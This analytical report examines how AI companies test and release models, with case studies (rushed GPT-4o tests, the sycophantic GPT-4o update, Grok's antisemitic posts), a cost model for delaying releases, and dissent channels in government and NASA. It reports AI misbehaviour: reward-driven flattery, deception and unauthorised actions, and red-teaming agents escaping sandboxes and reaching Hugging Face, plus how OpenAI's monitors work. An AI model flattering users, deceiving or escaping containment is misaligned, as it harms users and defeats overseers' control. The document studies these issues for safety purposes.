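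The tests for catastrophic risks took one week, despite complaints from employees. Sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days. An unnamed representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners". She said it had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

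The team had prepared for the short schedule. In April, the representative had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before launch, staff rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could start as soon as the model was ready. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little time to analyse the results.

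The fallback plan was a good idea because a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between a dangerous launch and an embarrassing cancellation. Eisenhardt saw a similar habit in fast companies, which prepared several options at once. But a fallback is useful only if the tests can detect a problem within the week and the reviewers have time to recognise it. The SAG could hardly have asked for a new laboratory study a few days before the launch.

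Outside testing was much less hurried than testing for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch and finishing after it. They tested versions of the model at different stages of training, so some of their early findings may not have applied to the version that users received. OpenAI published the system card on August 8, almost three months after the release.

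Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe followed, but some were upset that the company had treated its new safety process as an afterthought. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The testers' representative recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again." This is the clearest failure caused by haste among the cases, since the testers, their representative and the company's spokesperson all acknowledged in some way that the schedule was too tight.

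In autumn 2024, Kahn, Goldman and Hays reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that staff thought the company had also released its next major model, o1, too early.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that short testing periods had become normal at OpenAI. Eight people, either employees or outside testers, said they now had "just days" to evaluate new models, down from several months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Some got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Some researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons risks, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson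 pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

Similar complaints from eight people are decent evidence that testers felt rushed. But the comparison between months and days may exaggerate how much scrutiny the company removed. The six months for GPT-4 included work on making the model safer as well as measuring its dangers, and a test that took weeks to design for one model may take an afternoon to run on the next. Some work is much harder to speed up. To learn whether a model helps novices with laboratory procedures, a company has to recruit novices and wait for them to do the work.

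In 2026, OpenAI planned to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra the month after Astra, which left no room for six months between models. Long reviews could fit such a schedule only if they overlapped or began during training. OpenAI now does some review work before staff start using a model, so a count of the days before launch understates how long people have examined it. The count still fairly measures how long they have had the final version, which may behave differently from the one they tested first.

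### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even an update to an existing model can cause trouble if reviewers look for the wrong things. OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

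OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the mistake came from combining changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the reward signals that score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

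Before launch, OpenAI staff ran fixed tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests that could block a launch. Experts also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block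 a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users' response was positive, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because people like being flattered, so adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The testers had a different kind of evidence, but their objection was vague, and a company can't cancel every update that makes someone uneasy. OpenAI could still have spent a few days finding out what was bothering them, perhaps by asking them to collect the ten answers they liked least.

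Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that testers ran out of time. A longer review with the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. The review failed partly for lack of breadth, since the researchers who understood emotional reliance had no part in the launch tests, and partly because OpenAI gave the experts' impressions less weight than the users' ratings.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The reversal limited the damage, but nobody knows how many people acted on bad advice in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

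OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It would also announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it concluded that no launch was "small".

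The first promise seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over deception and unauthorised actions. The promise is more about authority than tests, because an expert who thinks a model is slightly off can now, at least in principle, prevent a launch even when the quantitative results are good.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. The omission appeared to break promises the company had made to the US government and at international summits to report on the safety of its models, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the announcement didn't mention safety.

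Google replied that the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback before the full launch, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. It said it had already done safety testing and adversarial red teaming, and would publish the model card once the model was generally available. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card either. Google's latest card was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, published more than a year earlier.

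Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the model's release. In the six-page card, Google promises a detailed technical report later, along with separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a group of British lawmakers wrote to Google in August, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments".

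Nobody has connected the missing card to any particular harm. Google's internal tests may have been thorough, and it is unclear how long they took or whether anyone at the company objected to the timing. The review lacked breadth because outsiders could use the model for three weeks but had almost no evidence about its safety to examine. A card published on launch day would still have come too late for them to influence the release. It might have influenced Google's own staff, though, because they would have had to finish the tests and write up the results before launch.

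Three weeks is also shorter than the delay for GPT-4o's system card, which was almost three months. Google has since published at least some model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to November 18, 2025, the day the model launched.

### Grok's sixteen hours

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed some of its code. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. This happened only days before the launch of Grok 4, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

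xAI apologised and said that the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which altered how Grok responded to posts on X. It deleted the old code, reorganised the system to prevent a repetition and published the new system prompt, as described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Musk gave different explanations. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so was easy to manipulate. Three days later he said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that the underlying model was taking in "too much garbage". If he was right, deleting old instructions would have removed the trigger but not the underlying weakness, and xAI would have needed to retrain or replace the model.

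It was also the second such incident in two months. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly made false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and then made the prompt public, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The harmful change behind the later incident reached users by accident.

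xAI has not said how long anyone tested the July update or whether anyone objected. The fault appeared within hours of ordinary use, so a brief trial on a copy of the live system would probably have revealed it. This makes Grok the best example of a release in which one more day might have prevented the harm. But a day helps only if someone has the job of checking the update and can stop it, and the former employees who later described xAI said that engineers put their work straight into the live product. That fits what happened in July, though they may have been describing a later period.

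Musk presented himself as a leading advocate for AI safety when he testified against OpenAI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that, under questioning, he admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. The lawyer's wording may have confused him, since the usual terms are "model card" and "system card". But if he really didn't know about the documents, the person with the most authority at xAI was not reading the standard summary of its safety evidence.

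### Comparing the cases

| Release | Time for testing | Who objected beforehand | Known harm | What mainly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Unknown | OpenAI, reportedly | Strange behaviour towards users | Authority |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Months of work with GPT-4 | OpenAI, reportedly | Insults, lies and distress | Breadth, perhaps also speed |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week for catastrophic risks | Safety staff | None known | Speed |
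| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Undisclosed | Nobody on record | None known | Breadth |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Undisclosed | Some expert testers, vaguely | Support for delusions and impulsive acts | Authority and breadth |
| Grok update, July 2025 | Undisclosed | Nobody on record | Antisemitic posts for 16 hours | Speed and authority |

In most of these cases, the company didn't consider what it was doing a full release. Microsoft called its work in India a test and the new Bing a preview. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, OpenAI expected its update to be subtle, and xAI was changing some code. All of these affected people outside the company. A rule that requires review before a "release" will therefore miss many such cases unless it also covers previews, updates and changes to a chatbot's instructions, and someone other than the launch team decides what needs review.

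These cases are weak evidence about whether speed causes failures, because nobody investigates the quick releases that went well. Suppose a company makes 40 releases, 32 of them quick, and five go wrong, including four of the quick ones. Quick releases account for 80% of the failures, but they also account for 80% of all releases, so both kinds fail at the same rate, one in eight. If only 20 of the 40 releases had been quick, the same four failures would give quick releases a failure rate of 20%, against 5% for the others. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which situation is closer to the truth.

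OpenAI appears so often in these cases partly because it has had more leaks than its rivals, published a candid post-mortem and had to defend itself in court. A company whose staff keep quiet will look more careful than it is. The cases also over-represent faults that users notice quickly, such as insults and flattery.

The uneventful launch of GPT-4o doesn't show that a week was enough. If hurried testing raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 100, 99 out of 100 hurried releases would still avoid one. Companies could make the question easier to study by stating in every system card, and for every update, how many days testers had with the final version. After a few years, researchers could compare quick releases with slow ones, including those that nobody had a reason to investigate.

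## What delay costs and which mistakes can be undone

Another week of testing may reveal a serious flaw, but it costs the company money and keeps the model from people who would benefit from it. Whether the week is worthwhile depends heavily on how much of the harm from a missed flaw the company could still prevent after release, so the number of days testers had doesn't settle whether they needed more.

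### A rule for waiting

Let p be the chance that a model has a serious flaw that earlier tests missed, and q the chance that extra review finds the flaw if it exists. H is the harm the flaw would do if nobody ever fixed it, r is the share of that harm that a fix after release would prevent, and C is the cost of the delay. Extra review finds a real flaw with probability p × q, and each time it does, it prevents the harm that a later fix would have come too late to stop. The company should therefore wait if

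p × q × (1 − r) × H > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 5%, q is 40%, the harm is $500 million and a week's delay costs $7 million. If the company runs the model on its own servers and could withdraw it in time to prevent 80% of the harm, the extra week is worth $2 million (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 × $500 million), so the company should release. If it plans to publish the weights and could prevent none of the harm afterwards, the week is worth $10 million, so it should wait. The company would break even on waiting if r were 30%.

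The company can use the same rule to decide when to stop reviewing. Suppose it waits a week before publishing the weights and reviewers find nothing. The chance of a serious flaw falls from 5% to about 3.1%. A second week of equally good review is then worth only $6.1 million, so the company should publish. Reviewers who want more time have a stronger case if they can name a test that nobody has run yet.

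For the worst harms, a tiny chance is enough to justify waiting. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If H is $100 billion and a later fix would prevent none of it, a week's delay that costs $7 million is worthwhile even if the chance of a flaw is one in 5,700. But no test can distinguish a chance of one in 3,000 from one in 30,000, so a company can't decide such cases by this calculation. It does better to require certain safeguards whatever its estimate of p.

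### Adding the cost of false holds

Extra review can also stop a model that was safe to release. If f is the chance that reviewers wrongly stop a safe model and F is the cost of each such mistake, the cost of review rises from C to C + (1 − p) × f × F. With f at 5% and F at $100 million, these mistakes add $4.75 million. The total cost is then $11.75 million, more than the $10 million the review is worth for published weights, so the company should now release in both cases.

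A second test can reverse this result. Suppose every objection leads to a second test that is right 90% of the time, and the company holds the model only if that test confirms the objection. The review then catches 36% of flaws instead of 40%, but wrongly stops only 0.5% of sound models instead of 5%.

| Case | Value of extra review | Cost of extra review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, r = 80% | $2 million | $7 million | Release |
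| Published weights, r = 0 | $10 million | $7 million | Wait |
| Published weights, counting false holds | $10 million | $11.75 million | Release |
| Published weights, with a second test | $9 million | About $7.5 million | Wait |

The second test takes time too, but the company would need it for only about 7% of models. Even if each test cost $5 million, it would add about $0.3 million to the average cost.

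### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the best available evidence on the cost of delay, although both interrupted training rather than the release of a finished model. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026).

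OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The standards also delayed some safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which suggests that it was trying to limit this delay.

The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure. It made this claim while arguing that all developers should accept common rules, so it had a reason to stress how much a company loses by pausing alone. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during those eleven days, for different reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much of any loss came from the pause and how much from shelving the model.

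The second pause also had benefits that a count of lost training days would leave out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, describes how the company's red-teaming agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that the company had isolated. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software when it resumed training.

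A delay for safety work can be short. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also promised more testing and security before any release, and slower development until it had the right safeguards. It released the model 27 days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would otherwise have launched, so the delay may have lasted anywhere from a few days to most of that time.

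### The price of monitoring

Monitoring is an ongoing expense, but it can partly replace waiting because a company that notices trouble sooner can prevent more of the harm. In OpenAI's system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule risks many brief, unnecessary pauses to avoid letting harmful activity continue for long.

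OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", because the 20% doesn't apply to unmonitored work. If monitored work made up 30% of a company's computing, the overhead would be about 6% of the total.

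Even 6% matters when computing power is scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026, demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Computing power that OpenAI used for monitoring could not serve the people it turned away. But a company that is turning customers away may lose less revenue by delaying its next launch, if the new model would have needed the same computers.

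### How well a company can estimate the risk

The chance of a flaw, p, is harder to estimate than the loss from a week's delay. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Its estimate of p was therefore too low. A company that relies on its own estimate of p will tend to skip review for the models whose abilities it has underestimated.

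It may also overestimate q. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff use of OpenAI's model for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. Another week of the same tests would probably have missed them too, whereas trying the model on real work raised q.

### Rivals and the pressure to release

In autumn 2026, about 75 days separated GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's next Astra release, GPT-6.2 Astra. A two-week hold would take up almost a fifth of that interval, compared with 4% if the company released one model a year. But when releases are frequent, holding back a model that was safe enough to release also does less harm, because a replacement arrives sooner. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough, customers waited only about seven weeks after its cancellation for a newer model.

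Competition distorts the decision about when to release because a company doesn't bear all the losses or receive all the gains from its choice. If a week's delay sends $6 million in sales to a rival, the company loses that money, but the rival gains it and most of the customers still get a similar product. Most of the harm from a dangerous release may fall on strangers. Both effects encourage a company to release too early. A smaller effect encourages it to release too late, because users often gain more from a good model than they pay for it, and a company may ignore that gain when it decides to wait.

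A rival's release can also reduce the harm that waiting prevents. Suppose a competitor has already published an equally dangerous model, so 60% of the harm would happen anyway. In the example with published weights, extra review is worth $4 million instead of $10 million, and the company should release its model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is a useful check because outsiders can dispute the company's reasoning. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, since a company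 could satisfy it by being slightly more careful than the least careful developer. If several companies relaxed their safeguards this way in turn, each could truthfully say it had added little to the risk, while the total kept rising.

In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

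An appendix replaces the old promise with three narrower commitments. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

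These commitments leave out the hardest case, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay when it is far ahead, and so has the least to lose by delaying, or when its competitors are careful too. In the hardest case, the policy does not require a delay. It requires Anthropic to explain in its Risk Report how its competitors' models affected its decision, and to say so if it thinks its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Readers would then know that the company had gone ahead with a dangerous model.

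### A limit that applies to everyone

If every developer had to wait, none would lose customers to the others. Suppose $6 million of the $7 million cost in the example is sales lost to rivals. Under a common rule, a week's delay would cost the company only $1 million, so the extra review would be worthwhile even for the hosted model, where it is worth $2 million.

Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September 2026. On November 22, Pachocki proposed something more specific: that developers agree on common training limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

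He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a model at that level gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about one half.

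Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models get lower scores per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 91. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens would average 0.7 per token, and the one that divides it into 182 would average 0.5. Anthropic would therefore seem closer to the limit than OpenAI only because it uses more tokens. Measuring the score per character on the same text would solve this particular problem.

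Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Publishing it first also has a drawback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz thanks the company and calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. But the score is measured before a model's later training, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how they behave and which tools they can use.

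Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They would base the first threshold on how well people can still monitor AI systems. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify its level, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a company that waits still can't be confident that its rivals are waiting too, so waiting can still put it at a competitive disadvantage.

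### Which releases a company can undo

Jeff Bezos's two-way doors are decisions with a high r. For a hosted model, r depends on how quickly the harm occurs and how quickly the company notices and acts. If a flaw would harm users steadily for 100 days and the company withdraws the model after five, it prevents 95% of the harm. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was roughly this kind of problem. If the flaw instead lets an attacker shut down a power grid on the first day, withdrawing the model on the fifth can at most prevent further attacks.

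OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on harms of the latter kind. A danger qualifies for its closest tracking only if people would feel the harm immediately or could not avoid it because no feasible remedy exists. For these dangers, r is close to zero even if the company hosts the model, so it should review a hosted release almost as carefully as a release of the weights.

| Type of release | What the company can do about a flaw | What it can't undo |
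|---|---|---|
| Use by staff | Cut off access and repair the model | Damage to its own or other people's systems |
| Vetted users | Withdraw access and warn each user | Misuse by a vetted user or through a stolen account |
| Hosted model open to the public | Restrict, repair or withdraw it | Harm done before anyone noticed |
| Published weights | Publish a corrected version | Copies of the old version |

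A staged release limits harm while the company learns about the model, but the harm doesn't always shrink in proportion to the number of users. If a flaw makes the model give bad medical advice, releasing it to 2% of users should cause about 2% of the harm of a full release. If the flaw lets the model help someone build a weapon, one malicious user among that 2% could cause as much harm as a full release would. In the second case, vetting users matters more than limiting their number.

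Publishing weights requires different tests as well as more caution. Outsiders can train the model further and remove its safeguards, so OpenAI's framework calls for testers to do such training if the company plans to release the weights. Under the framework, releasing an existing model's weights is also a significant change that may require a new review. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use models. If a model turns out a year later to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can still restrict access to a hosted version but not to published weights.

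A company can keep the ability to withdraw a model by hosting it first and publishing the weights later. Suppose that three months of hosted use would expose 60% of serious flaws. If none appears in that time, the chance that the model has one falls from 5% to about 2.1%. Another week of review before publication is then worth only about $4 million, so the company can publish without it. However, hosted use won't reveal what people could do by retraining the model, so the company still has to review that separately. And if someone steals the weights, the company can no longer withdraw the model from everyone who has it.

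### When waiting does harm

Delay can also harm people. Attackers keep breaking into computers while a company holds back a model that could have found the weaknesses first. Suppose that in the example with published weights, defenders would use the model to prevent $10 million of damage each week. The cost of waiting would then rise from $7 million to $17 million, and the company should publish at once.

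A better choice, though, is to give defenders access while the review continues. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, and OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). By June, OpenAI was offering a more capable and more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). If early access prevents most of the $10 million in damage, the cost of delaying the general release falls back towards $7 million, and waiting is again the better choice.

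For cybersecurity, the delay may be part of the benefit. A model can find a weakness in minutes, but the software's maker still has to write a fix and its customers have to install it. If attackers and defenders received the model on the same day, attackers could use the weakness before most customers were protected. Giving defenders the model several weeks earlier allows time for the fix to be written and installed. This helps less if the weaknesses are in old equipment that nobody maintains, or if attackers will soon have a similar model from another developer.

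Who gets early access then determines who benefits. A large software company can examine its own code and protect millions of customers at once. A small hospital with no security team is unlikely to get early access, so it benefits only if its suppliers get access and someone at the hospital installs their fixes.

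## How formal dissent channels have worked in government, spaceflight and nuclear regulation

AI companies have had formal channels for staff to object to a release for only a few years, so there is little record of what these channels achieve. The US State Department, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, have run dissent channels for decades.

*Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compares the dissent channels of six agencies. It distinguishes channels that report dissent from channels that resolve it. In the first kind, leaders learn of an objection but may do nothing about it. In the second, someone investigates the objection and the agency reaches a formal position on it. The State Department's channel only reports dissent, while NASA and the NRC have procedures for resolving it.

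### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In November 1970, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Nixon demanded that the department fire the signers, but it did not. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the department gave officers a right to submit dissenting statements in February 1971. The first detailed instructions, issued that November, didn't require anyone to act on a dissent. An association of younger officers objected, and in April 1972 the department made its policy planning staff responsible for distributing and answering the messages.

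The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the procedure as it stood that year. Any US citizen employed by the department or certain related agencies could write about a substantive question of foreign policy, but contractors could not. Writers were supposed to try ordinary routes first. They didn't need a supervisor's approval, and an ambassador who received a dissent message had to transmit it promptly. The planning staff had to give copies immediately to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials, acknowledge the message within two working days, and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Managers could not hold a dissent against its author in a performance evaluation, and anyone who retaliated could lose their job. The disputed policy stayed in force while the message was under review, and the rules gave the writer no right to appeal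 the reply.

Staff sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Some seem to have had an effect. In 2013, the diplomat David Holmes complained that overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hindering American diplomacy. The diplomats' professional association credits his message with making the department's leaders reassess their approach. According to POGO, Joseph Cassidy had a more typical experience when he challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq. He doesn't recall a formal reply, and heard much later that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

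Berndt and Holzer argue that dissents often influence a policy's details or timing, or how leaders think about the same problem years later. One is a department historian and the other used to oversee the channel, so they know its files well but have some reason to defend it. Outsiders can't check most of their claim because recent messages remain secret.

The best-known dissents opposed a president's main policies. In January 2017, Donald Trump barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. Over a few days, more than 1,000 State Department employees signed a memo against the ban. It leaked, and the White House press secretary said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Trump replaced the order only after federal courts had blocked it, so the memo deserves little credit for the changes. The Supreme Court allowed a later version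 to stand. The memo's main author told POGO that she never suffered retaliation herself but believed one colleague had.

Around July 13, 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul sent a cable about the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. According to press reports, they warned that the Afghan government could collapse quickly and urged a faster evacuation. McCaul (2023), then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited reports that 23 people had signed the cable. In the committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024), Ahmed, who ran the policy planning staff, said his office had done little on Afghanistan until the cable arrived, then quickly began to study what a Taliban takeover would mean for diplomatic recognition and counterterrorism.

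The cable changed some preparations, but the withdrawal went ahead, and the Taliban took Kabul on August 15. *US Military Warnings of Dire Situation in Afghanistan During Withdrawal Ignored* (2024) reports that the department says it was already discussing plans with the military, so it is hard to say how much the cable affected the evacuation. The channel's deadline can also be too long for a fast-moving crisis. Under the 1998 rules, a reply on the thirtieth working day would have come on August 24, nine days after Kabul fell.

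A larger protest in 2025 achieved even less. More than 700 people signed a cable opposing the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, according to NDTV's *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID*. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the cable with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the administration still dismantled the agency. One signer said the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the cable existed.

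Hundreds of signatures don't seem to help, then, when the signers object to something the president is determined to do. Holmes apparently achieved more on his own because he proposed a change that his superiors could make without abandoning their aims. Similarly, an AI company's chief executive may accept an objection to one safeguard much more readily than an objection to the whole launch.

The ban on retaliation has also been weak in practice. In 1978, a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for his dissent messages. It removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not punish the ambassador, who stayed in office for three more years. After another ambassador retaliated against two subordinates in 1994, the Secretary of State reprimanded her, but she too kept her job.

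### Challenger and Columbia

NASA adopted its dissent procedures after two accidents in which engineers had raised concerns beforehand. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal properly. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous launch. The overnight forecast was well below freezing.

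NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Its engineers repeated their objections, but a senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The company's managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. Thiokol nearly had a veto, since a NASA manager on the call had said he would not launch against the company's advice. But the executives who could use it worked for a company that depended on NASA's business. The engineers, who understood the danger best, had no way to reach anyone above the managers on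 the call.

The engineers had also presented their evidence poorly. The discussion that night focused on earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights had launched in both warm and cold weather. The commission also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about one in 300. An independent reviewer might have asked for this comparison, which required no new tests.

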